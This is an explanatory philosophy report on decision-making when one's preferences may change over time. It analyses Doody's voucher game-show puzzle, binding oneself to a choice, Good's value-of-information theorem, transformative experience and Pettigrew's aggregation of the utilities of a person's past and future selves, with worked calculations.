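The two approaches come apart when both margins are below $50. You will then take whichever trip comes with the voucher. If you put it in box B and your preference shifts, you will be at the beach with $50 when you would rather be skiing with $50. By the preferences you have then, you are worse off by *d*. If your preference doesn't shift, you are better off by *b* than if you had used box A. The condition is therefore

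(1 − p)·b ≥ p·d

p ≤ b / (b + d)

The bribe was worth paying at any *p* by your present preferences, but now it has a cost that grows with *d*. The sudden reversal also disappears. With *b* = 10, the threshold is 10/59 when *d* is 49 and 10/60 when *d* is 50. It stays at 10/60 for larger *d* because you can then lose only the voucher.

If a shift would reverse a contestant's preference but leave it equally strong, so that *d* equals *b*, the threshold is 1/2 again. So Doody's figure can hold for a contestant with slight preferences, but only if they expect the new preference to be equally slight and rate the outcomes by the preferences they will have at the time.

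### A voucher that affects what you will want

Putting the voucher in box B might make you more attached to the beach. Ruth Chang, whose view Doody discusses, thinks that when your other reasons fail to settle a choice, you can create a new reason by an act of will. You might commit yourself to the feeling of sand under your feet, and so give yourself a reason to choose the beach. Bradley describes related views, on which putting the money toward one holiday makes you prefer that holiday. He objects that they require our choices to change our attitudes too much. Putting $50 toward the beach could also have the opposite effect and make you start to wonder about the slopes.

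Let *p*A be your credence that you will come to prefer skiing if you put the voucher in box A, and *p*B your credence that you will if you put it in box B. Assume again that the voucher adds *v* to either trip and is too small to change which one you take, and rate the trips by your present preferences. Box B is then worth

pB·u(A) + (1 − pB)·[u(B) + v]

and box A is worth

pA·[u(A) + v] + (1 − pA)·u(B)

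Subtracting the second from the first, box B is permissible when

v·(1 − pA − pB) + [u(B) − u(A)]·(pA − pB) ≥ 0

The first term is about the voucher and whether you are likely to take it with you. The second is about the trip, and multiplies how much you now prefer the beach by how much more likely you are to go there if you choose box B. If the placement has no effect, *p*A and *p*B are equal, so the second term is zero and the condition is again *p* ≤ 1/2.

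Your choice in Round 1 now affects which holiday you go on, so the strength of your present preference no longer cancels out. Suppose you prefer the beach by 80 and the voucher is worth 50. If *p*A is 0.8 and *p*B is 0.55, the sum is −17.5 + 20 = 2.5, so you may put the voucher in box B even though you will probably want to ski whichever box you use. If *p*A is 0.2 and *p*B is 0.45, the sum is 17.5 − 20 = −2.5, so you should use box A even though you will probably still want the beach.

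For a contestant who prefers the beach by 800, even a very small influence on the chance of a shift matters. If choosing box B lowers that chance by two percentage points, the reduction is worth 16, about a third of the voucher's value.

What counts as an influence on your preferences can depend on which decision theory you use. Hedden's formula for expected utility uses your credence in each outcome on the supposition that you perform the act. He notes that this formula comes from *evidential* decision theory, and that *causal* decision theory, which looks at what an act would bring about, has a slightly more complex one. The difference doesn't matter for his purposes, but it can matter here. Suppose that putting the voucher in box B wouldn't affect your preferences but would be a sign that your taste for the beach is likely to last. Then *p*B is lower than *p*A, and on the evidential definition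 this counts in favour of box B. A causal decision theorist would ignore it and use a single *p* for both boxes, since the placement wouldn't cause the taste to last.

### What the condition leaves open

If you meet the condition for your case, putting the voucher in box B in Round 1 was permissible by the standard of expected utility, because it was at least as good as the alternative given what you then believed and wanted. In Round 2, taking box A was the best choice by the preferences you had at that point. Doody accepts that you seem to have acted rationally at each time, but thinks your behaviour over the two rounds still looks irrational.

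Your forecast may have been unreasonable. The calculation takes *p* as given, however you arrived at it. A contestant who changes their mind every few minutes, and knows it, might still put *p* at 0.1. Hedden would then fault the belief and not the decision, as with Professor Procrastinate. Doody's contestant is easier to defend because Round 2 follows immediately, and most people can reasonably expect a preference between two holidays to last that long.

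The condition also takes your change of heart as given, though you learned nothing new about either trip between the rounds. If changing your preferences so quickly for no reason is irrational, you may have been at fault even though you chose correctly before and after the change.

We have also assumed that you could not bind yourself in Round 1. If you could have, you would have no excuse for ending up with skiing alone, whatever the value of *p*, because you could have bound yourself to skiing with the voucher.

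The calculation assesses each choice separately, so it does not rule out a diachronic requirement on the two together. But if your forecast and your change of heart were both reasonable, and you had no way to bind yourself, anyone who still thinks you were irrational must find the fault in the combination of the two choices.

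## Is a bet on your own future values like a bet on a die?

Someone who leaves a $50 voucher behind because they have started to like skiing seems to have behaved foolishly. To find out why, Doody compares them with someone who leaves a voucher behind because of a die.

In his Gamble Game Show, one box contains a cruise and the other a stay on a dude ranch, which is a cattle ranch that takes holiday guests. You don't know which prize is in which box, but you and everyone watching know that the host has rolled a six-sided die to decide. If it landed on six, the ranch stay is in box A and the cruise is in box B. Otherwise, they are the other way round. In Round 1 you put the voucher in one of the boxes. You then learn which prize is where, and in Round 2 you pick a box.

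You slightly prefer the ranch, and there is a five-sixths chance that it is in box B, so you put the voucher there. Unluckily, the die landed on six, which means the ranch is in box A. You still want it, so you take box A and leave the voucher behind.

This is a diachronic misfortune, since you could have had the ranch and the voucher. But Doody doesn't think it looks irrational, because you made a sensible bet and lost. The contestant in the Generous Game Show seems to have done the same, yet Doody thinks we judge that contestant more harshly.

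### The same odds and the same loss

We'll call the two cases the die bet and the value bet. Doody doesn't say how likely your values are to shift in the value bet, but we can set the probability at 1/6 to match the die.

The first-round condition for the die bet takes only a few lines. Let *p* be your credence that the die landed on six, let R be the ranch holiday, and let R+ be the ranch holiday with the voucher. You will take the ranch wherever it is, so putting the voucher in box B has an expected utility of

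(1 − p)·u(R+) + p·u(R)

and putting it in box A has an expected utility of

p·u(R+) + (1 − p)·u(R)

The first is at least as great as the second when *p* ≤ 1/2, the condition Doody found for the value bet. When *p* is 1/6, contestants in both games gain the same amount by choosing box B over box A: (5/6 − 1/6) × $50, or $33.33. If they are unlucky, both go home with the trip they want by then, but without a $50 voucher they could also have had.

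Whether the two bets match depends on how strong your preferences are. Suppose you would pay only $5 extra for your favourite trip. In the die bet, you would always take the box with the voucher, and you should still put the voucher in box B, where the ranch probably is. In the value bet, if any new taste for skiing would be worth more than $50 to you, the earlier formula for slight preferences gives a threshold of only 1/11. By your Round 1 preferences, you should therefore use box A, even though the odds are the same as in the die bet. To keep the two games alike, assume from now on that every preference between trips, before or after a shift, is worth more than $50.

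### Intentions, self-knowledge and control

One possible difference is that the contestant in the value bet abandoned an intention. On this view, putting the voucher in box B was the first half of a plan to go to the beach, and it is irrational to drop a plan for no good reason. The contestant in the die bet planned to take whichever box had the ranch in it, and followed that plan.

Doody replies that the contestant in the value bet need not have intended anything. They predicted what they would feel like doing in Round 2 and acted on that prediction. He says that when you intend to do something, you generally want your later self to do it whether or not they feel like it. If you intend to go for a run tomorrow, you want to go even if you wake up wanting to stay in bed. But someone who only predicts that they will want the beach may be happy for their later self to go skiing instead.

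This shows that the case doesn't need a broken intention, but readers may still imagine one. If you put money towards a beach holiday you want and then go skiing, you look much like someone who has dropped a plan. A better test would be to ask people about a contestant who says in Round 1 that they don't care which trip they get but expect to want the beach later. If that contestant also seems irrational when they go skiing, a broken intention can't be the explanation.

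A contestant who loses the bet wasn't necessarily wrong about themselves, a mistake that Doody grants can seem closer to a failure of rationality than being wrong about a die. Someone with a credence of 1/6 that their preference will shift isn't proved wrong when it does. If their tastes really do change one time in six, they should expect to lose one such bet in six, just like someone betting on the die.

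The shift is still weak evidence that they were overconfident, because it was three times as likely to happen with a true chance of one in two as with a chance of one in six. Rolling a six in the die bet gives no such evidence, because everyone already knew the odds.

Doody considers whether mistakes about oneself might be special because you control which box you take, whereas nobody controls how the die lands. He answers that you control which box you take in Round 2, but it is not obvious that you control it in Round 1, when you make the bet. The bet was also on what you would prefer, not what you would do, and it is even less obvious that you can control your future preferences.

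This reply would fail if you could bind yourself in Round 1, because the two losses would no longer be alike. You would have no excuse for the loss in the value bet, but the loss in the die bet would still not be irrational. If you preferred the ranch by $60, for example, your best plan would be to put the voucher in box B and then take whichever box has the ranch, and you would lose the voucher one time in six.

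### Why your later preferences may be as external as the die

Doody also replies more generally that if time-slice rationality is correct, your future self's preferences are external to your present self "in much the same way" as the facts about which prize is in which box.

This relies on Hedden's thesis of impartiality between your other selves and other people. Suppose a friend will pick the box in Round 2 and you will both go on the trip she picks. Your credence is 5/6 that she will want the beach, so you put the voucher in box B, but she picks skiing. You have lost a bet on someone else's tastes, which seems no more irrational than losing a bet on a die.

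Suppose the bet is instead on your own tastes a few minutes from now. You might have the same kinds of evidence as you had about your friend, such as past choices and how often people change their minds about holidays. If impartiality is true, your forecast of your own tastes should guide you just as your forecast of hers did. The bet on yourself was then as reasonable as the bet on her, and you broke no extra requirement by losing it.

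Doody doesn't argue for time-slice rationality in his paper, and someone who rejects impartiality can say that your relation to your later self differs from your relation to a friend. But even if we accept impartiality, a friend isn't quite like a die. You might wish you could overrule your friend's choice of trip, whereas knowing how the die landed would only help you get the trip you wanted. Your later self differs from the die in the same way, and we can quantify the difference.

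### Waiting and binding

The following calculation is original to this report, not Doody's. Suppose that in both games you would pay $60 more for your preferred trip, and that *p* is 1/6. If your preference shifts in the value bet, you will prefer skiing by more than $50. Suppose also that we rate everything by your Round 1 preferences and count the trip you now like less as worth 0.

If you put the voucher in box B and choose freely in Round 2, the value bet is worth 5/6 × 110 + 1/6 × 0 = $91.67. The die bet is worth 5/6 × 110 + 1/6 × 60 = $101.67, because you get the ranch even when you lose the voucher.

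First, suppose the host lets you keep the voucher until you know your Round 2 preference, or until you know how the die landed, and then put it in the box you are about to take. Being able to wait saves you $50 one time in six, so it is worth $8.33 in both games.

Suppose the host offers to bind you in Round 1 to taking box B, along with the voucher you put in it, instead of letting you wait. In the value bet, this guarantees you the beach and the voucher, worth $110, so you gain $18.33. In the die bet, you get the ranch and the voucher five times in six, and the cruise and the voucher one time in six, which is worth 5/6 × 110 + 1/6 × 50 = $100, so you lose $1.67.

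| | Value bet | Die bet |
|---|---|---|
| Voucher in box B, free choice in Round 2 | $91.67 | $101.67 |
| Place the voucher after the uncertainty resolves | $100 (+$8.33) | $110 (+$8.33) |
| Voucher in box B, bound to take box B | $110 (+$18.33) | $100 (−$1.67) |

In the die bet, your later self wants what you want and knows more than you do, so it makes sense to leave the choice to them. In the value bet, your later self has learned nothing new about the trips and may want something else. One time in six, they will give up an outcome that you now value at $110 for one that you now value at $0.

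The contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures. If you prefer one trip by *b*, where *b* is more than $50, and the probability of a shift or a six is *p*, binding yourself gains you *p*(*b* + 50) in the value bet and costs you *p*(*b* − 50) in the die bet. So whenever *p* is above zero, you should accept the offer in the value bet and refuse it in the die bet.

If your friend were going to pick the box, you would also gain $18.33 by fixing the choice in advance, so the calculation isn't specific to your own future tastes. It depends on the difference between a fact that helps you get what you want and a change in whose wants determine the choice. Someone who accepts impartiality can accept that distinction too.

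It also matters that we used your Round 1 preferences. Suppose we instead rate each outcome by the preferences you will have in Round 2, and that after a shift you would prefer skiing by $60. If you are bound to box B and your preference shifts, you keep a $50 voucher but miss a trip you would by then value at $60 more. You are $10 worse off one time in six, an expected loss of $1.67, the same as in the die bet.

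This complicates Doody's reply about intentions. A contestant who only wants their later self to get what they want will treat the value bet like the die bet and refuse to be bound in either. A contestant who wants the beach now, and would want their later self to go there even if their values changed, has a reason to accept being bound. If they can't be bound, they may still have formed no intention and made no mistake. But in Round 1 they would have objected to skiing without the voucher even if they had known their values would shift, whereas the contestant in the die bet would have approved of taking box A if they had known the die would land on six. That may be part of why the value bet looks worse, although Doody's own explanation is that the contestant could still have hidden their loss.

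### Good's theorem

The figures for the die bet reflect a general result. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, given certain assumptions, free information never has negative expected value for someone who maximises expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits the idea to an earlier unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

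In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the problem as a choice between acting now and acting after a free experiment. Our games take this form if we compare deciding everything in Round 1 with deciding everything in Round 2. The two sensible options are "all B", where you put the voucher in box B and take box B, and "all A", where you do the same with box A. The other two leave the voucher behind.

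Here is the die bet, with each result multiplied by its probability.

| Die bet | Not a six (5/6) | Six (1/6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B | 5/6 × 110 = 91.67 | 1/6 × 50 = 8.33 | 100 |
| All A | 5/6 × 50 = 41.67 | 1/6 × 110 = 18.33 | 60 |

If you decide now, you have to pick one row, and the better row is worth $100. If you first learn how the die landed, you can pick the larger number in each column, which is worth $91.67 + $18.33 = $110, so the information is worth $10.

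It could never be worth less than nothing, because the largest number in a column is at least as large as the number in any particular row. That is the core of the proof. If g(k, j) is the entry for experimental result *k* and act *j*, then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The left side is the value of deciding later and the right side is the value of deciding now. They are equal only if one act is at least as good as the others in every column. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to uncertain information, such as a glimpse of the die from across the studio.

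The table for the value bet, rated by your Round 1 preferences, looks different.

| Value bet | Still prefer the beach (5/6) | Now prefer skiing (1/6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B | 5/6 × 110 = 91.67 | 1/6 × 110 = 18.33 | 110 |
| All A | 5/6 × 50 = 41.67 | 1/6 × 50 = 8.33 | 50 |

"All B" has the larger number in both columns, so by your present preferences it is better than "all A" whatever you learn about your later preferences. But if your preferences shift, you will choose "all A" anyway. Deciding later is therefore worth $91.67 + $8.33 = $100, which is $10 less than deciding now.

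This doesn't refute the theorem, because the value bet breaks one of its assumptions. Skyrms points out that the decision maker must be certain that they will update their credences properly and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. He imagines a "compulsive loser" who learns from the experiment correctly but then chooses the worst act. Your later self in the value bet chooses what they like best, but the calculation uses your present utilities throughout, and by those utilities they choose the worse act, as the loser does. Schwarz's reconstruction of the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* explicitly assumes that your basic desires don't change.

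Schwarz also describes cases where information does harm without changing your basic desires. Suppose you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you prefer the novel for its suspense. If you first read a plot summary that reveals the villain, you will then prefer the biography. The summary ruined the suspense but didn't change your desire for a suspenseful book, so this isn't a value shift, though it can look like one. The theorem doesn't cover the case because learning who the villain is changes what you get from reading the novel, while learning how the die landed has no such effect on a ranch holiday.

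Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false even as advice about free and reliable information. They would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Their advice fits both games quite well. In the die bet, you want your choice of box to depend on where the ranch is. In the value bet, waiting makes your choice depend on which trip you will prefer, which you don't want if you want the beach regardless.

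Outside game shows, a delay often brings both new information and a chance that your values will change. We can combine the two by supposing that, in the die bet, you also have a credence *q* that you will come to prefer the cruise before Round 2, however the die landed. If you decide everything later and your preference has shifted, you will take the cruise with the voucher, which you now value at $50. Deciding later is then worth

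110·(1 − q) + 50·q = 110 − 60q

Deciding now is still worth $100, so by your present preferences you should wait only if *q* is at most 1/6. If *q* is higher, the risk that you will change your mind outweighs the benefit of knowing how the die landed.

### Can you know the odds?

You can work out the odds for a die by counting its faces, but you have no comparable way to work out how likely you are to change your mind. So far, we have treated 1/6 as meaning the same thing in both games. A deeper difficulty, raised by the philosopher L. A. Paul, is that you sometimes can't know how much you will value something until you have experienced it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2017) sets out Paul's argument and the debate that followed.

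Paul discusses experiences that teach you something you couldn't learn any other way. A scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room can't know what it is like to see red until she steps outside. Becoming a parent is similar for some people. To calculate the expected utility of applying to adopt a child, you need the utility of being a parent, which you can't know in advance. Paul concludes that you can't make such a decision rationally in the way decision theory requires.

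Pettigrew notes that the argument applies only to some versions of decision theory. If your utilities merely summarise your preferences, you can learn them by observing your choices. The argument also assumes that you have to reason from your utilities. If you only have to choose the act with the highest expected utility, you can do so without knowing your utilities.

Even on the version that Paul has in mind, there is a natural answer. You can treat your own future utility as one more thing you are uncertain about. Suppose 10% of parents give parenthood a utility of 10, 60% give it 3, and 30% give it −12. If you are sure that your application would succeed, and you set your credences to match these figures, the expected utility of applying is

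0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

Doody does much the same in his second tree of the Generous Game Show, where your later preference appears as a chance point.

Paul objects that a decision made this way isn't authentically your own, because you have deferred to other people's values. Pettigrew contrasts the prospective parent with someone who settles a moral question by following social norms. That person doesn't treat the norms as evidence of what they themselves think is right, whereas the prospective parent uses the statistics because they are evidence about the parent's own utilities.

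Sarah Moss has a different objection, which Pettigrew also reports. She thinks that a credence can be knowledge, and that only a credence that is knowledge can give you a reason to act. Suppose you know that about 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, so you have a credence of 0.007 that Pettigrew will. You also know that he is a 35-year-old man, and you can't rule out that the rate for 35-year-old men is quite different. Moss therefore thinks your credence is not knowledge. Figures for parents in general have the same weakness, because the figures might be different for adoptive parents, or for parents with your kind of family support.

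If Moss is right, you can know that a fair die has a one-sixth chance of landing on six, but you probably can't know that you have a one-sixth chance of changing your mind about a holiday. That would make the two games different, but it wouldn't separate bets on yourself from bets on the rest of the world. Pettigrew points out that Moss's objection also applies to a doctor who knows that a treatment cured 98% of the patients in a trial, since her patient may belong to a group with a different cure rate. It would apply to many bets on the weather too. Yet if you buy a concert ticket because the forecast is good and then it rains, you don't seem irrational, so a lack of known odds can't be what makes the value bet look bad.

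Pettigrew thinks Moss has misidentified the problem. If you know that Craig has an identical twin you can't tell from him, your belief that the man in front of you is Craig is unjustified, as well as falling short of knowledge. The same is true if you copy your credence from a statistic about one group you belong to while aware that your other groups might matter. You can form a justified credence without ruling out the other possibilities. For example, someone who is moderately anxious, and suspects that anxious people feel differently about parenthood, can spread their credence over the ways those feelings might be distributed and use the resulting credence.

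Moss could say that a credence formed in this way may be justified but still isn't knowledge. Pettigrew answers that requiring knowledge is too strict, since when the stakes are high we would hardly ever know even that it is at least 50% likely to rain in the next ten minutes. This seems right for decisions, because people have to make them with whatever evidence they have. Pettigrew also reports that Paul and Moss both accept using statistics for trivial new experiences, such as choosing between Vegemite and Marmite when you have tried neither. Deciding how to use a $50 voucher is much closer to that than to becoming a parent, especially if you have been skiing and to the beach before.

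You often don't need an exact shift probability. If you know only that it is between 0.1 and 0.4, box B is the better place for the voucher at every probability in that range. You have a problem only if the range includes probabilities on both sides of 1/2, such as 0.1 to 0.6. Pettigrew describes liberal theories, which permit any act that is best for at least one probability in the range, and conservative theories, which permit only acts that are best for all of them. If the range is 0.1 to 0.6, a liberal theory permits both boxes and a conservative one permits neither.

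You also don't need exact odds to know whether to bind yourself. By your present preferences, binding is worth something in the value bet if there is any chance your values will shift, so a vague forecast leaves you unsure only about how much it is worth. But vague odds can affect the value of waiting even if your values are stable. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the leading theories of how such people should choose.

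### Confidence and strength of feeling

The odds of a value shift are also harder to pin down than the odds of a die for another reason. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who think a menu of later options is at least as good as any smaller menu drawn from it, and who may prefer two menus combined to either alone. He proved that, under suitable conditions, these people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

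We can write a model of this kind with explicit probabilities. Let π(s) be the probability that you will have taste *s*, and let U(a, s) be the utility of item *a* to someone with that taste. The value of a menu *x* is then

V(x) = Σₛ π(s) · max U(a, s)

where the maximum is over the items *a* in *x*. The trouble is that each probability appears only as a multiplier of a utility. If you double the probability of a taste and halve all its utilities, the product stays the same. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, says that standard models of this kind therefore cannot separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about which taste they will have.

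Ann and Ben are contestants in the Generous Game Show. Ann is five-sixths confident that she will still prefer the beach in Round 2, and she would care about her holiday and the voucher as much in one mood as in the other. Ben thinks he is as likely to want skiing as the beach, but everything would matter to him five times as much in a beach mood. For both of them, the beach mood carries five times the weight of the skiing mood, so they rank all menus the same way and both put the voucher in box B.

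If they both end up skiing without it, we can't tell from their Round 1 choices that Ann was confident and Ben was not. The die bet doesn't have this problem, because everyone knows the odds, and how the die lands doesn't affect how much you care about a ranch holiday.

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended Kreps's approach in 2001. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007), a correction that strengthened some of the 2001 axioms, explains that their models allow people to want commitment as well as flexibility. A contestant in our games who pays to be bound to box B, for example, prefers a smaller menu to a larger one, which Kreps's condition rules out. With the extension, an economist can infer which future tastes a person allows for, but still can't separate the probability of each taste from how strongly the person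 would feel if they had it.

More evidence can separate them. Sadowski lets people's choice of menu depend on objective circumstances as well. *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, by Ahn and Sarver, adds what people later choose from the menu. If we watched Ann and Ben play many times, and they had forecast their tastes correctly, Ann would go skiing about once in six games and Ben about once in two.

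This limits what an observer can learn from a single bet, but the bet is no less rational, since Ann and Ben both chose the option with the higher expected utility. It also affects the claim that the two games match if we rate outcomes by later preferences. We found the same expected loss of $1.67 from binding in both games because we assumed that a dollar would matter as much to you after a shift as before it. If it mattered only half as much, the loss in the value bet would be equivalent to 83 cents now.

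### When the risk has a value of its own

The calculations so far treat the chance of a value shift only as a weight on the outcomes. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that this omits the value that risk itself can have. For many mountaineers, danger is part of what makes climbing worthwhile, and a climb without it would be a different experience. A climber who doesn't want to break a leg may still value facing that possibility.

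Choices that could change your values carry risks of a similar kind. Randell describes someone who becomes a teacher because they care about students, knowing that they might grow cynical or come to value their colleagues' approval more than good teaching. If they keep caring, they can be proud of it in a way they could not have been without a real chance of failing. A risk can also make an experience worse. For example, a parent gains nothing from the possibility that their child will be harmed.

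Randell argues that the standard method of measuring utility, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, can't capture this. You give the best outcome a utility of, say, 10 and the worst 0. To measure the utility of something in between, you find the gamble between the two that you like exactly as much as having it for certain. If that gamble has a 75% chance of the best outcome, the thing has a utility of 7.5.

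The problem is the words "for certain", because if someone guarantees that you will reach the summit, you no longer face the risk that made the climb valuable. Randell argues that redescribing the outcome as "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb" doesn't help, since a danger you are certain to survive isn't a real danger. Asking experienced climbers or teachers for their utilities doesn't help either, because they also need a way to measure them.

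If this is right, someone might reasonably turn down the offer to bind themselves in a value bet because they want to stay open to change. In our example, they would need to value that openness at more than $18.33. But Randell would probably object to adding the value of openness as a separate sum, since on this account the risk is part of the experience.

Randell accepts that teaching would be "objectively better" without the risk of becoming uncaring, but also says that removing the risk would make the experience less valuable. This is a weak point in the argument. Perhaps both claims are true because the students would be better off and the teacher would have less to be proud of, but then we need to know whose good the utility is supposed to measure.

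Risk can also have value when the outcome doesn't involve a change in yourself. Randell cites Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley's argument that winning a lottery can be worth more to you because you were unlikely to win. By the same reasoning, you might enjoy the die bet partly for its suspense. Randell thinks the standard method works well enough for mundane outcomes, which presumably include a choice between two holidays. The intrinsic value of risk may help explain why becoming a parent is unlike betting on a die, but it gives us little reason to judge the contestant who went skiing more harshly than the one who went to the ranch.

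## Whose values decide whether things went badly

In the value bet, the offer to bind you to box B was worth $18.33 by your Round 1 preferences but cost you $1.67 by your Round 2 preferences. To decide whether to accept, you need to know which preferences should count. You also need to know this to judge whether the result was a misfortune, because "by your own lights" can refer to either set.

Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* is about decisions of this kind. Burri (2022) discusses one of his cases in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernando's pension scheme lets him make an irreversible choice to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He now wants to opt in, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets.

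### Present values only

The simplest answer is that Fernando should opt in because that is what he wants now. On this view, his later wish for portraits matters only as much as his present values make it matter, for instance because he cares about being happy when he is old.

*Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh 2001) traces the view to David Hume and defends it. The main argument is that a value can justify what you do only while you have it. Pettigrew's case of Blandine makes this plausible. For years she wanted to play in a band, but she has completely lost that desire and is now committed to studying particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If old desires kept their force, she would have a reason to join the band, even though she no longer wants anything the band could give her.

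The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that the view has absurd consequences, which MacIntosh sets out. On this view, you could have a reason to prepare for something you know you will have reason not to do, or no reason to prepare for something you know you will want. You could also have a reason to do something you will later have reason to undo, as the Russian nobleman did at twenty. Nagel thinks that anyone who chooses like this treats their future self as less real than their present one. He concludes that reasons must be timeless, so that what counts in favour of an act doesn't depend on when you care about it.

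Some of these conflicts go away once we describe the desire more carefully. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, imagines that when you order a huge meal, you also want dessert to follow, although by then you will be too full to want it. If you want dessert only on the condition that you still want it when it comes, you don't now prefer a future in which you get an unwanted dessert, so your present values agree with your later ones.

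The same may be true of Pettigrew's Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month for a free trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. If he wants thrills only for as long as he enjoys them, his present values give him no reason to pay. But Fernando wants charities to have the money whether or not he still cares about them when he retires. Nagel's objection applies to unconditional desires like this one, and someone who thinks only present values count has to accept that Fernando may overrule his older self.

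### Giving your other selves a say

Deferring instead to the values you will have when you live with the result doesn't work as a general rule, and two of Pettigrew's cases show why.

Deborah wants a baby, but she has a virus that means a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk, and she much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will most likely come to love that child so much that she would rather have had them than any other. Her later values would then approve of a choice she has excellent reason not to make.

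Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the novel won't meet them, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it. Her later values will favour the option she didn't choose, so she can't choose in line with them. If later values also decide what counts as a misfortune, she will suffer one whichever she chooses.

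Bricker gives authority to the values a person holds at every stage of life. He imagines a man who sets himself goals in his youth and achieves them all, but in old age is disgusted by the time he wasted on them. The life is a success by his early values and a failure by his later ones. Bricker thinks neither verdict is acceptable alone. The life would have been more prudent if the man had satisfied both selves, perhaps by growing into someone who could accept his earlier goals, and less prudent if he had disappointed his younger self as well.

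Bricker draws a tree of every point in a person's life at which they could have acted differently, and calls each path through it a "life-strategy". A theory of prudence must combine the person's changing preferences into a single "timeless" ranking. The ideally prudent person follows the best available path by that ranking, which means they suffer no diachronic misfortune by it.

Bricker's standard of prudence is very high, because he judges an act by how it would actually turn out, whether or not the person could have known. A contestant who puts the voucher in the more likely box and loses through an unlucky roll of the die has been imprudent in this sense. Bricker therefore doesn't claim that it is always, or even ever, rational to be prudent, and offers only an account of which life goes best.

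The account also has to address how your acts help determine what you will want. Bricker points out that telling you to satisfy your timeless preferences is circular when your choice will partly determine them. You have to compare both the preferences each act would give you and how well that act would satisfy them.

Judging how well a life goes at each time by the person's values at that time seems to reward people for learning to want whatever they are going to get. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri can train as a police officer or work in conservation. Given her present values, she would find police work frustrating. But the job would probably change her values, and it would then suit the new ones very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If all that matters is how well her job matches her values at the time, she should join the police. Bricker accepts that a prudent person,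 where possible, "makes himself such as to want what he gets", but Aneri may reasonably object to changing who she is for such a small gain.

### Averaging your selves' utilities

Pettigrew treats your past, present and future selves as a group that has to decide together. According to Burri, his Aggregate Utility Solution first gives each outcome a group utility, which is a weighted sum of the utilities your different selves assign to it. It then uses your present credences to calculate expected utility as usual. If wᵢ is the weight of self *i*, and the weights sum to one, the value of an act A is

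V(A) = Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | A) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Uᵢ(Oⱼ)

The formula doesn't include past and future credences separately because, if your present credences are defensible, you have already taken your past and future ones into account.

Giving all the weight to your present self brings back the view that only present values count. Spreading the weight is attractive because no single self can then impose its wishes on the others however bad the result is for them. A self that cares a great deal about an outcome can outweigh one that cares little.

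We can see the effect in the voucher game, using our own figures rather than Pettigrew's. Suppose the voucher is worth $50 to every self and the probability of a shift is 1/6. Before a shift, you value skiing at 0 and the beach at 60. After a shift, you value skiing at 200 and the beach at 0. If there is no shift, your later self keeps the original values.

| Outcome if your preferences shift | Earlier self | Later self | Equal weights |
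|---|---|---|---|
| Beach with voucher | 110 | 50 | 80 |
| Beach without voucher | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Skiing with voucher | 50 | 250 | 150 |
| Skiing without voucher | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Suppose you choose by the equally weighted average in both rounds. Putting the voucher in box B and choosing freely later is worth 5/6 × 110 + 1/6 × 100 = 108.33. Putting it in box A is worth 5/6 × 60 + 1/6 × 150 = 75, so box B is the right choice.

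If the host binds you to box B, the expected value is 5/6 × 110 + 1/6 × 80 = 105. Binding now lowers the expected value by 3.33, whereas it raised it by 18.33 when only your earlier values counted. In Round 1 you no longer have a reason to restrain your later self, because you both rank the outcomes the same way. But if your preferences shift, you still take box A and leave the voucher behind, getting an outcome worth 100 when you could have had one worth 150.

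Averaging with fixed weights therefore removes the conflict between your selves but not the misfortune. You lost the voucher because you didn't know in Round 1 which trip you would take, and you couldn't have found out by combining your values in any way.

Taking a weighted average of your past, present and future utilities can prevent a misfortune that you foresee. Suppose the Russian nobleman at twenty assigns a utility of 10 to giving only to the left, 6 to giving to neither side, 4 to giving to both and 0 to giving only to the right. At sixty, he assigns 10 to giving only to the right and 0 to giving only to the left, and his other utilities are unchanged. If he weights both ages equally, giving to neither side is worth 6, giving to one side is worth 5 and giving to both is worth 4. If he uses these averages at both ages, he won't sign the contract at twenty or give to the right at sixty,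 and he will keep his $100,000.

The results change if each self favours itself. Suppose each self in the voucher game gives itself a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. After a shift, your later self values skiing without the voucher at 180 and the beach with it at 56, so they go skiing. Your earlier self values those outcomes at 20 and 104, so binding is worth (104 − 20)/6 = 14 to them, and the conflict returns. In general, if your earlier self gives itself a weight of *w*, binding is worth (260*w* − 150)/6 to them, which is positive when *w* is above about 0.58.

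The nobleman also loses again when the self-weights are 0.9. At twenty, he expects his older self to give to the right whether or not he signs. He now values both gifts together at 4 and a gift to the right alone at 1, so he signs, and he gives away all his money to no effect.

### Comparing selves and choosing weights

Averaging your selves' utilities makes sense only if they are on the same scale. The scale doesn't matter when only one self is choosing, but rescaling one self's utilities and not the other's can change the average.

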